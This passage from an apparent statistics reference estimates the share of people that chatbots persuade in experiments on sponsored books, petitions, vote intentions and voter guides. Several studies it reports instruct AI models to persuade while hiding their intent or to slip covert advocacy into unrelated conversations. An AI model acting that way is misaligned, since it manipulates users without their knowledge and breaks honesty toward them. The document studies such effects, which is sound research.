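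People dropping out after the conversations diverge can bias the comparison. Suppose 120 of the 400 people who engage would vote yes regardless, and the chatbot persuades nobody. If it annoys 40 of the other 280 into leaving before the final question, 120 of the remaining 360 vote yes, which is 33.3% instead of 30%. The chatbot then appears to have persuaded 3.3% of people.

Equal drop-out in the two arms doesn't rule this out. Opponents of the measure might abandon the persuasive conversation while people bored by recycling abandon the neutral one. Researchers can protect the comparison by collecting the outcome from everyone who started. If they can't, they can calculate a worst case by assuming that everyone missing from one arm reached the outcome and nobody missing from the other did.

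### Choosing a sponsored book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a Kindle title to receive after the study. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that moved sponsored titles up the results. Others talked to a chatbot, which ran on one of five AI models and promoted sponsored titles in different ways:

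| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored titles near the top | 22.4% | 18.3 to 26.5 |
| Chatbot, sponsored titles listed first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 22.5 to 31.2 |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 56.4 to 65.9 |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 50.6 to 60.4 |
| Chatbot told to persuade while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 35.9 to 45.5 |

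The target outcome is choosing any sponsored book. The shares below are this reference's calculation, assuming monotone response. In every row, exposure means talking to the chatbot that 61.2% of its users followed to a sponsored book:

| What people would have used instead | Always | Mobilised | Never | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shop that promotes nothing | 20.0% | 41.2% | 38.8% | 51.5% |
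| Search page | 22.4% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 50.0% |
| Chatbot with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 47.0% |
| Chatbot that hides its intent | 40.7% | 20.5% | 38.8% | 34.6% |

No participants used a shop without promotion, but we can predict how often they would have picked a sponsored book there. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so whatever book a person would have picked had a one-in-five chance of being sponsored.

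The never share is the same in every row because it depends only on what people did after talking to the persuasive chatbot. The always share doubles from the first row to the last, because how many people would have chosen a sponsored book anyway depends on what they would have used instead. A retailer replacing its search page with a chatbot would use the second row. A regulator who would allow paid placement but ban persuasive descriptions would use the third. The third row is also the closest to a placebo comparison, since both groups talked to a chatbot.

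The chatbot may still have influenced an always type. She might have chosen one sponsored novel from the search page and a different one on the chatbot's advice, but she counts as an always type because both were sponsored.

Monotone response is doubtful when the alternative is the search page. A conversation brings up different books from a search, so some people who would have found a sponsored title by searching probably chose an unsponsored one after chatting. Without the assumption, the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, again calculated for this reference, are wide:

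| Compared with the search page | Lowest | If the two choices are unrelated | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilised | 38.8% | 47.5% | 61.2% |
| Demobilised | 0% | 8.7% | 22.4% |
| Always | 0% | 13.7% | 22.4% |
| Never | 16.4% | 30.1% | 38.8% |

The middle column shows the results if what a person would choose by searching is unrelated to what she would choose after chatting. That is a reasonable guess for someone browsing without a title in mind. If it is right, the chatbot led nearly half of the participants to a sponsored book and almost 9% away from one.

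Researchers could not have identified the mobilised participants by asking whether the chatbot had steered them. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive version reported noticing any bias or promotion. At least 34.4% chose a sponsored book because of the chatbot's persuasion, even without assuming monotone response (that persuasion put nobody off a sponsored book). So at least 12% were mobilised but reported noticing nothing. Warning people in advance and adding labels lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

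Choosing a free book is a much weaker commitment than buying one. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar instead of the book, only 30 to 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. After the researchers revealed which titles were sponsored, that share fell about 5 more points in each group that had used a persuasive chatbot. The mobilised share for actual purchases could therefore be much smaller than 38.8%.

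### Signing a petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on a real political act, signing a petition, with 14,779 British adults. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of eight petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition and the right of asylum seekers to work. About four-fifths talked to an AI model told to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. The rest had a placebo conversation with a model about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. Conversations lasted about seven minutes.

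Everyone could then sign the petition. A signature counted only if the person entered a name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition and pressed the button to sign. The persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025. The second experiment, in March 2026, used newer models and new persuasion strategies, and the increase was 19.7 points.

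Under monotone response, these differences are the mobilised shares. The second experiment had about 8,000 people in the persuasive arm and 2,000 in the control arm, so sampling error should be no more than about 2.5 points either way. Drop-out could not explain the effect either. After random assignment, 4.0% of participants left the first experiment and 2.9% left the second. If drop-out was the same in both arms, the most extreme assumptions about the missing people would give a mobilised share between 8.3 and 16.3% in the first experiment and between 16.2 and 22.0% in the second, by this reference's calculation.

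The main text of the article gives the difference in signing between the arms but not the rate in either. An appendix lists the control group's rates petition by petition. The always and never shares depend on those rates, and so does the answer to how many signers needed the chatbot. The following calculations for the second experiment show how much they matter, using three invented control rates:

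| Control group signing (invented) | Always | Mobilised | Never | Persuasion rate | Signers who signed because of the chatbot | Highest mobilised share without monotone response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 19.7% | 75.3% | 20.7% | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| 20% | 20% | 19.7% | 60.3% | 24.6% | 49.6% | 39.7% |
| 40% | 40% | 19.7% | 40.3% | 32.8% | 33.0% | 59.7% |

The persuasion rate cannot be lower than the mobilised share, so it is at least 19.7% whatever the control rate. But depending on the control rate, the chatbot could have caused most of the signatures or only a third of them.

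Many of the people the chatbot mobilised had probably not changed their minds about the cause. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it increased signing mainly among people who already supported the petition, and changed attitudes mainly among those who did not. Someone who has long opposed facial recognition, and signs a petition against it because of a conversation with the chatbot, is a mobilised type for signing and an always type for holding the view.

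The strategies that changed attitudes the most were also not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue shifted attitudes the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second.

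These correlations are too imprecise to show that the two effects are unrelated. With so few conditions, the 95% intervals run from roughly −0.5 to 0.5 and from −0.6 to 0.8. The evidence about who responded is more informative. It suggests that counting signatures and counting changed minds would identify largely different people. The number of changed minds can't be calculated from the attitude effects, because the researchers reported them as average shifts, which were 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations in the second experiment.

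### Changing a vote intention

The best-known figures on chatbots and voting come from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). The researchers ran experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. Participants said how they would vote, talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and then said again how they would vote.

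Each experiment had two arms, one for each candidate's chatbot, and no neutral conversation, so the comparison for the pro-Harris chatbot is the pro-Trump one. A mobilised type is someone who would intend to vote for Kamala Harris after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot but not after talking to the pro-Trump one. This includes people the pro-Harris chatbot would win over and people the pro-Trump chatbot would draw away from her, so the mobilised share is probably larger than it would be if the comparison were a neutral conversation, such as one about recycling.

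Lin and colleagues published the differences between the arms and the regressions behind them. The shares below are this reference's calculation from those regressions, which adjust for how people intended to vote beforehand. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard version of the chatbot and, in Poland, for the first round:

| Candidate | Always | Mobilised (95% interval) | Never | Highest mobilised share without monotone response |
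|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, US | 48.5% | 3.1% (1.7 to 4.4) | 48.4% | about 4% |
| Trump, US | 38.8% | 2.2% (1.0 to 3.4) | 59.0% | about 3% |
| Carney, Canada | 44.9% | 8.4% (5.1 to 11.8) | 46.6% | about 10% |
| Poilievre, Canada | 26.0% | 9.8% (6.7 to 12.9) | 64.2% | about 10% |
| Trzaskowski, Poland | 30.5% | 9.5% (4.5 to 14.4) | 60.0% | about 14% |
| Nawrocki, Poland | 13.4% | 6.3% (2.2 to 10.3) | 80.4% | about 9% |

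The bounds are narrow because the researchers recorded each person's earlier voting intention. Without that information, up to 51.5% of the US sample could have been mobilised for Harris, with nearly as many demobilised. But the regression implies that at least about 98% of the people who already intended to vote for her still intended to after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot. Of the people who had not already intended to vote for her, at most about 2% intended to after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot. Together, these figures mean that at most about 1.1% of the sample could have been demobilised.

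News reports gave a different measure. According to *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*, among people who at first said they would not vote for the candidate their chatbot supported, one in 21 switched to Harris and one in 35 switched to Trump after the conversation. Futurism gave the same ratios as shares of all participants. The Spokesman-Review reported one in 25 for the United States, close to the average of those two ratios, and about one in ten for Canada and Poland.

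The regressions support the first description. If one in 21 of all participants had switched to Harris, they would make up more than 9% of those who did not initially intend to vote for her, but the regression puts that share at about 5% at most. The ratios therefore appear to be before-and-after counts among people who did not start out supporting the candidate, and they do not subtract the switches in the other arm.

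Some of those people would have switched anyway. One in 21 is 4.8%. Among people who did not initially intend to vote for Harris, the regression puts the difference between the two arms at about 2.9 points, so roughly 1.8% must have switched to her after a chatbot had argued for Trump. The same calculation for Trump gives:

| Among people not initially voting for the candidate | Harris | Trump |
|---|---|---|
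| Switched after the candidate's own chatbot, as reported | 4.8% (1 in 21) | 2.9% (1 in 35) |
| Switched after the rival's chatbot, calculated | about 1.8% | about 1.3% |
| Difference, calculated | about 2.9% (1 in 34) | about 1.6% (1 in 64) |

Under monotone response, the second row consists of always types, people who would have switched to the candidate whichever chatbot they used. They account for nearly two in five of the reported switches to Harris and almost half of those to Trump. Some may have been undecided and settled on an answer while explaining their views, and others may have answered carelessly the first time. More people would probably have switched after a neutral conversation, because a chatbot arguing for the rival presumably discouraged some of them. These estimates are rough, since the regressions measure the difference between supporters and non-supporters imprecisely.

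The reported figure of one in ten is better supported in Canada and Poland. Among people who did not initially support the candidate, the arms differed by about 11 points for each Canadian candidate, 12 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 7 for Karol Nawrocki. Facts seem to have mattered a great deal for some of these switches. When the researchers told the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, its effect on voting for Pierre Poilievre fell from 9.8 points to 2.9.

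A before-and-after count also leaves out people who would have stopped being supporters without the chatbot, so even an accurate count of switches would not equal the mobilised share.

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that the American chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote, which fits mobilised shares of 2 to 3%. The effect on vote intentions seems to have lasted for Harris. When the researchers surveyed the American participants again more than a month later, the difference between the arms was still 3.0 points (95% interval 0.4 to 5.5). For Trump, the difference was 0.0 points (−2.6 to 2.6).

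Their main analysis of persistence is more favourable. It measures how much of each person's immediate change remained a month later, and gives 50% for voting for Harris and 63% for voting for Trump. But people who would have changed their answers anyway and kept the new ones also raise those figures, so the comparison between arms is a better guide to how many people remained mobilised.

Drop-out is a bigger concern here than in the petition experiments because the US effects are small. Of the 2,457 Americans who completed the opening questions, 151 did not finish. According to *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the peer-review file published with the article, the platform did not save partial conversations, so the researchers could not see when people left. They found no evidence that drop-out differed between the arms. If it was equal, worst-case assumptions about the missing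 people would put the difference in voting for Harris anywhere from −3.3 to 9.0 points. Either extreme would require everyone who left one arm to favour Harris and everyone who left the other not to, which is very unlikely. Still, the US result, unlike the petition result, depends on the missing people being fairly similar in the two arms.

In a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelics, Lin and colleagues did include a control chatbot. Among 99 strong opponents, the persuasive chatbot raised support by 14.8 points on a 100-point scale compared with the control. We cannot tell from this average how many of them would have voted yes.

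### People who agree to talk

All these shares describe people who joined and finished a study, not people who would seek out such a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour and warned that people may be hard to engage outside a paid survey. David Rand, a senior author on the vote experiments, makes a similar point in Waldron (2026), *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*: a chatbot can persuade only people who talk to it. If a campaign invited a million people to chat, and 5% accepted and responded like the participants in the second petition experiment, the campaign would gain about 9,850 signatures, or about one per hundred invitations.

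Those who accepted might not respond like paid participants. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* acknowledges that people who choose to join studies involving AI may be easier to persuade than those who do not. The American participants had also been told that the AI was neutral. A campaign could not honestly say that about its own chatbot, and a warning like Orchinik and Rand's could weaken the chatbot's effect.

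The direction of the difference may depend on the target outcome. People who choose to open a campaign's chatbot are likely to be sympathetic already. The petition experiments suggest that sympathetic people are the easiest to move to action, so the mobilised share for signing could be higher among them than among paid participants. The share who change their minds could be lower, because the vote experiments moved candidate preferences most among the other side's supporters, who have the least reason to open the chatbot.

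## Experiments in which people choose how far to engage

In ordinary use, a chatbot can argue for a policy only when a conversation provides an opportunity, and most conversations are about something else. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla, measured how much a chatbot persuades people under those conditions.

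### Eight weeks with a covert advocate

The researchers built an assistant much like ChatGPT, with web search, voice and a phone version, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 enrolled. After roughly four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups:

- For 1,422 people, the assistant received a private instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.
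- For 1,106 people, it received no such instruction.
- The other 632 also used the unmodified assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey. Everyone else had a placebo conversation about autumn.

The assistant had a private instruction to raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and not to mention it if no opening arose. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, but they chose the subjects. The researchers picked basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits naturally into talk about jobs, money and automation.

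The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across the argument, but after five weeks only a third had seen any mention of basic income. They then gave all three groups a daily economics story and suggested conversation topics, and the share who had seen a mention rose to 60% by the end.

In this experiment the nudge is the private instruction, and exposure is having at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. This is stricter than counting mentions, some of which were too hedged to be arguments. In the covert group 44.4% were exposed, compared with under 1% of the others. Among the 81% who answered the final survey, the difference was larger, 51 percentage points, because people who dropped out had heard the argument much less often. Compliers are therefore people whose everyday conversations gave the assistant a chance to argue its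 side. Defiers could make up at most about 1% of the sample, since almost nobody heard the argument without the instruction.

Velez and colleagues measured attitudes with an index of three questions. They also treated one question, on paying every adult $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical ballot measure. The table gives their results with 95% intervals. The complier figure for the ballot question is the assignment effect divided by 0.51:

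| Movement towards the side argued | Covert, everyone assigned | Covert, compliers | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude index, standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.068 (0.000 to 0.136) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Ballot question, percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | about 2 (−3 to 7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

### How many people it mobilised

Assuming monotone response, the covert assistant mobilised about 2% of compliers, though the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 7%. The overt conversation mobilised 21% of participants. Almost everyone assigned to it took part, so there is no need to divide that figure by a first stage.

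The target outcome depends on which side the assistant argued. If it argued for basic income, the target is supporting the $1,500 payment. If it argued against basic income, the target is not supporting the payment, so a supporter who became neutral counts as mobilised. Some participants were probably at the target from the start. For example, a person could favour basic income in principle, and so hear arguments against it, while already being unsure about $1,500 a month. If she stayed unsure, she would be an always type without having changed her mind.

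The experiment was too small to measure a share as low as 2%. To detect an effect four times out of five with a conventional two-sided test, researchers need a true effect about 2.8 times the standard error. The standard error on the ballot question was 1.36 points, so the assignment effect would have had to be 3.8 points:

2.8 × 1.36 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 7.5% of compliers.

If the true share is 2%, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result only about one time in nine. Detecting an effect that small reliably would take more than 35,000 people at the final survey instead of 2,566. Adjusting for participants' earlier attitudes made the estimate much more precise. Without it, the standard error could have been as large as 2.0 points, and the smallest detectable share about 11%. The attitude index is more sensitive because it also picks up changes in attitude among people who didn't switch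 between supporting and not supporting the payment.

The result still rules out anything close to the 21% for the overt conversation, but it is consistent with both an assistant that persuaded nobody and one that persuaded one complier in twenty.

The published figures do not include the always and never shares. Velez and colleagues report the difference between the groups on the ballot question, but not how many people in each group reached the target outcome or how that varied with exposure. The local persuasion rate must be at least as high as the mobilised share, so the best estimate of its minimum is 2%. It could be far higher if most compliers were already on the assistant's side. The same data are missing for the overt conversation, whose persuasion rate is at least 21%.

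A small extra table would settle this. With almost no always-takers, as in the canvassing experiment, readers could calculate the never share directly from the exposed people in the covert group who did not reach the target outcome.

### Slant, repetition and suspicion

The complier estimate assumes that the private instruction changed views only through conversations in which the assistant argued its side of basic income, which may not be true. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, but the instruction was present in all of them. It could have tilted an answer about taxes or automation without naming the policy, and the researchers' classifier would have missed the effect. People who saw only hedged mentions also count as unexposed.

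If this kind of influence moved just 0.5% of the covert group to the target outcome, it would account for half of the one-point effect, and the share of compliers mobilised by counted exposure would be about 1%. The assignment effect does not depend on this assumption. Whatever the route, the instruction probably moved a net total of no more than 3.7% of the whole group.

Exposed participants had an average of 2.7 conversations in which the assistant argued its side, but the calculation treats one such conversation the same as ten. Always-takers made up under 1% of the sample, so any extra conversations they had could hardly affect the estimate. The 2% is therefore an average over the different amounts of persuasion that compliers received, and it does not show the effect of any particular amount.

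More frequent arguments did not produce a detectably larger effect. To predict how often the assistant would find an opening to persuade, the researchers replayed participants' earlier conversations under the private instruction. The third of participants with the most predicted openings later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. The effect on attitudes changed by −0.003 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation of predicted openings (95% interval −0.045 to 0.038).

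This is weak evidence that repetition made no difference. An effect proportional to the number of persuasive conversations would have risen by only about 0.014 for each standard deviation of predicted openings, which is well within that interval.

Some users noticed something wrong. Compared with the control group, the covert group rated the assistant about 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for bias. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they sent about as many messages as the control group during the eight weeks.

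The assumption of monotone response fails if suspicion made some compliers keep views they would otherwise have given up. If the assistant had this effect on 3% of compliers, it must have persuaded about 5% to produce the same net effect of about 2 percentage points.

All participants had also read in the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information. In the experiments by Orchinik and Rand, a warning roughly halved persuasion, but participants read it just before a conversation that had to last at least three exchanges. A line in a consent form weeks earlier probably had less influence. All three groups read that line, so it does not bias the comparison, but an assistant might have persuaded more people if they had not been warned.

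### Why rare exposure is only part of the explanation

Low exposure alone does not explain why covert persuasion failed. If compliers had moved about as far as people who had the overt conversation, the assignment effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations, and the ballot question would have shifted by nearly 11 points. The actual assignment effect was 0.034 standard deviations, and the ballot question shifted by 1 point.

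The overt effect on the index was about 10.5 times the covert assignment effect. Limited exposure accounts for a factor of about 2, because only half the group were compliers. Even among compliers, who heard the argument, the covert effect was only about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. The covert effect was, if anything, larger among the people who had used the assistant most before the experiment, which suggests that compliers were not unusually hard to persuade.

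Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark in a conversation about something else is a much weaker treatment than a sustained argument. The sentences that named basic income had a median total of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. Compliers read the argument more than once, so their total may not have been far below 212 words, but they read it in fragments, weeks apart, while trying to do something else.

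Both models behind the assistant persuaded people in a separate experiment with 1,000 participants before the launch. A single conversation about basic income shifted attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. Hiding the assistant's instructions did not prevent persuasion either. In July, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had secret instructions either to stress social media's benefits for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, more than twice the later complier effect, which was measured on a different subject. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks, and by the final survey it was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant.

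That decline suggests that timing may be another reason. Participants answered questions about basic income minutes after the overt conversation, but often days or weeks after a covert remark. Among those who had a conversation with an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before the final survey, the complier effect was 0.14, about two-fifths of the overt effect. Among those with an opening in the previous week, it was 0.087. Velez and colleagues caution against reading these figures as causal, because the groups are defined by what people did after assignment. The researchers cancelled a planned second survey because the first effect was very small, so nobody knows how long either effect on basic income lasted.

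The two methods may also have worked on different people. The covert assistant moved opponents of basic income by 0.057 standard deviations and supporters by 0.022, perhaps because arguments for the policy were easier to slip in than arguments against it. The overt conversation had a larger effect on supporters (0.42) than on opponents (0.22). Someone who would be mobilised by an open argument may therefore be a never type for the covert version.

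To seek a larger effect, a company could tell its assistant to argue more forcefully, but users might not like the replies. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that had led the covert assistant to mention basic income and generated new replies to them under the overt instruction. A program trained to predict which answers people prefer scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the overt ones. Participants also rated the overt conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher than the placebo conversation for trying to persuade them.

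### Chatbots that inform without taking a side

Ash and colleagues compared *BallotBot*, a chatbot that did not argue for a side, with California's official voter guide. Everyone assigned to the chatbot used it at least once, but they chose how long to spend on their own questions and whether to come back later. They asked an average of about nine questions. While they could consult it, chatbot users answered 13.7 percentage points more of the harder quiz questions correctly than guide users. A week later, without either source, the two groups scored the same.

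A tool that makes a ballot measure easier to understand should encourage people to vote on it, so for turnout the natural form of monotone response is that the chatbot discouraged no one from voting. In the guide group, 85% reported voting on the measure they had studied, and the chatbot changed this by −0.7 percentage points (standard error 2.3). Under monotone response, the chatbot is therefore unlikely to have mobilised more than about 4% of participants. But only 15% of the guide group did not vote on the measure, so 4% would be about a quarter of the people the chatbot could have mobilised. The comparison is also with the official guide, which may itself encourage people to vote.

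*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports a more positive result. In an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, people who used a neutral chatbot expressed stronger intentions to vote. Both findings can be true, because some people who intend to vote don't end up voting.

The direction of the vote has no such natural target, and without monotone response the averages reveal little. The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds below take the yes vote in the guide group and add the chatbot's estimated effect, leaving sampling error aside:

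| Measure | Yes with guide | Yes with chatbot | Moved to yes | Moved away from yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | 65.6% | 66.6% | 1 to 34% | 0 to 33% |
| Rent control | 53.3% | 61.9% | 9 to 47% | 0 to 38% |
| Tougher sentences | 52.7% | 61.7% | 9 to 47% | 0 to 38% |

On the minimum wage, the chatbot may have changed as few as one vote in a hundred or as many as two in three. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. More than a third of participants did not answer the last survey, and only 218 to 262 people reported a vote on each measure, so the experiment could reliably detect only average effects of at least about 16 to 19 percentage points. Pooling the three measures would add precision, but the result would be hard to interpret because a yes vote was the more left-wing choice on the minimum wage and rent control but the tougher choice on crime.

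The same problem arises with a voting-advice chatbot that asks users which issues they care about and explains where the parties stand. Semra Sevi at the University of Toronto developed it with colleagues including Velez and Donald Green, one of the researchers behind the six-city canvassing experiment. Macdonald (2026), in an article for the university, describes three experiments with nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who had no party affiliation. The largest was held close to the 2024 US election. Sevi plans to use the chatbot in Canadian high schools.

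The chatbot raised users' knowledge of party positions by about 13 percentage points on the issues they cared about and 4 points on others, but had little effect on party preference or voting intention. The team's preprint, *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), also reports weaker effects on vote preferences and opinions of the parties than on knowledge.

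Sevi suggests that polarisation may have made young Americans reluctant to align with a party even after learning more. Shifts in opinion could also have cancelled out, if the chatbot moved some users towards the Democrats and about as many towards the Republicans.

Researchers can look for such changes by measuring each person's preference for the party the tool would recommend to them. They must determine that recommendation before randomly assigning who sees the advice. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues recorded the advice this way in a study of a voting-advice tool without a chatbot during the 2024 British general election. Using the tool shifted people's party preferences toward the advice they received. An analysis of each party's average support could have missed this shift.

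### Who goes back to the chatbot

Ash and colleagues also compared people by how much they used their source. About one in seven participants went back to the chatbot or the guide between the first two surveys. Those who returned to the chatbot scored 9.2 percentage points higher on the second quiz than chatbot users who did not. This difference doesn't show that more conversation produced more knowledge, because participants chose whether to return instead of being assigned to do so by chance.

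But the people who returned differed from the others in more than age and party. More of them followed traditional media, and they scored about 3 points higher on the first quiz, before they could return, though that gap could be due to chance. Ash and colleagues found that the 9.2-point difference persisted after they adjusted for participants' measured characteristics, but they present it as descriptive.

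The randomised comparison is too imprecise to show whether returning really added 9.2 points. If it did so for one chatbot user in seven, the whole group's average would rise by only about 1.3 points. The difference between the chatbot and guide groups was −0.3 points, with a standard error of 1.7.

Comparing people who returned to the chatbot with people who returned to the guide would not solve the problem either, because Democrats made up 67% of the first group and 50% of the second. Suppose that 85% of Democrats and 30% of everyone else vote to raise the minimum wage whatever they read. The yes vote would then be about 67% in the chatbot group and 58% in the guide group, a gap of 9 points even though nobody was persuaded.

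To measure the effect of returning, researchers would need to randomise a second nudge, such as a reminder sent to half of the chatbot users. Ash and colleagues sent a reminder to everyone.

### AI summaries in search results

Many people encounter AI-written text without opening a chatbot, because search engines place a summary above or among the results. Users can read it or skip it, and moving it up the page might nudge them to read it. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Some pages had no AI summary, and the rest had one that stressed either benefits or harms, placed at random at the top or in the middle of the results.

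The researchers did measure reading, but only by asking. Participants who said they had noticed a summary then reported whether they had read or skipped it. Position made little difference to their answers:

| Summary stressing | Read it, at top | Read it, in middle | First stage | Extra attitude shift at top | Shift ÷ first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 78.3% | 72.1% | 6.3 points | 0.145 | 2.3 |
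| Harms | 76.9% | 74.7% | 2.2 points | 0.255 | 11.7 |

The attitude scale runs from 1 to 6, so nobody can move by more than 5 points, and a complier effect of 11.7 is impossible. With such a weak nudge, chance alone could produce a ratio this large. But the exclusion restriction is also doubtful. People who see a summary first may interpret the remaining results differently because of it, so its position could change the views of always-takers, who would have read it wherever it appeared. Xu and colleagues had predicted this kind of anchoring. Self-reports are another weakness, because about a fifth of participants were wrong about whether their page contained an AI summary.

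Showing or withholding a summary works better as a nudge than changing its position. People who are not shown a summary cannot read it, which rules out always-takers and defiers, and about 75% of those who were shown one said they read it. Compared with no summary, one that stressed benefits made attitudes 0.375 points more favourable, and one that stressed harms made them 0.398 points less favourable. If only people who reported reading the summary responded to it, the effect on them was about half a point in each case.

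These are averages on a scale, so the mobilised share can't be calculated from them. If the researchers published the percentage of people on each side of the midpoint, readers could calculate the lower limit on the persuasion rate for the whole sample without relying on the reports of reading. Jun and Lee recommend always reporting this limit, because it requires no data on exposure.

The published means and standard deviations allow a rough guess. If attitudes followed a bell curve, about 48% of people would have been favourable without a summary and 58% with one that stressed benefits. The persuasion rate would then be at least 10 ÷ 52, or about 19%. The same calculation gives about 20% for summaries that stressed harms, with an unfavourable attitude as the target. Real answers may cluster at the ends or the middle of the scale, which would change both figures. The figures also describe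 attitudes immediately after people looked at a page chosen for them, on a subject they had not decided to search for.

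## Evidence without a random nudge

Most people who ask a chatbot about an election decide to do so themselves. Surveys and usage records show roughly how many people do this, but not how many of them the chatbot persuaded. Researchers can estimate the number persuaded without a random nudge, but they have to make other assumptions about how people came to use the chatbot.

### Who asks without a nudge

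The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, surveyed 2,499 adults around the time of the 2024 general election. Its paper *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had asked a chatbot for information directly relevant to their vote.

American survey figures from 2026 vary with the question asked. In a February survey of 5,119 adults by Pew Research Center (2026), 13% said they used chatbots to get news. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found in April that about 56% of 1,000 adults never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% did so at least occasionally. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) describes a May poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots. Young voters and voters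 of colour were the most likely to plan this. Someone who asks a chatbot one political question a year could be among the 44% but not the 15%.

AI companies can count conversations directly. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. In about 0.01%, someone asked whom or what to vote for. That is about one in fifty of the election conversations, but the estimate is rough because it is based on about 25 conversations or fewer.

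On Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most users wanted information, such as where a candidate stood. Users were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or making a choice in low-profile contests, such as judicial races or ballot measures.

A small share of conversations can involve a much larger share of people. If every user had 20 conversations in a week, and nobody had more than one about the election, 0.51% of conversations would involve about 10% of users. So Anthropic's percentages don't contradict the survey figures.

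The people in these surveys and logs who already ask chatbots about elections would mostly be always-takers in an experiment that invited people to use a chatbot, so the experiment would provide little evidence about their responses. Many other people might be never-takers. In Verasight's poll, 63% were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate, and 38% were completely uncomfortable.

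Researchers could learn about existing users with a different nudge, such as paying randomly chosen users not to ask chatbots about politics until after the election. People who stopped because of the payment would be compliers for that nudge, even though they would be always-takers for an invitation. Researchers could also randomise what the chatbot argues instead of whether people use it, as the eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive assistant did.

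### Asking users whether a chatbot changed their vote

Asking users whether a chatbot changed their vote would be much cheaper than running a randomized experiment, but users know only how they voted after using it and have to guess how they would have voted otherwise.

The Los Angeles Democrat interviewed by The Philadelphia Inquirer was torn about her vote for mayor and wanted to stop the Republican candidate, Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of City Council member Nithya Raman. Suppose she did so and told a pollster that Claude's advice had decided her vote. If she would otherwise have reached the same conclusion by reading a news story about the race, she is an always type, and her answer would be wrong even though she believed it.

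People can also fail to notice that a chatbot influenced them, as at least 12% of participants did in Salvi and colleagues' book-shopping experiment. In Lin and colleagues' US experiment, by contrast, roughly two in five of the reported switches to Harris would have happened even after a conversation with the pro-Trump chatbot. The people who made those switches could truthfully say that they changed their minds during the conversation, but not that the chatbot's arguments caused the change.

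Let *m* be the share of users who are mobilised types, *s* the share of mobilised users who say the chatbot changed their vote, and *f* the share of other users who say so. The share of all users who say so is then

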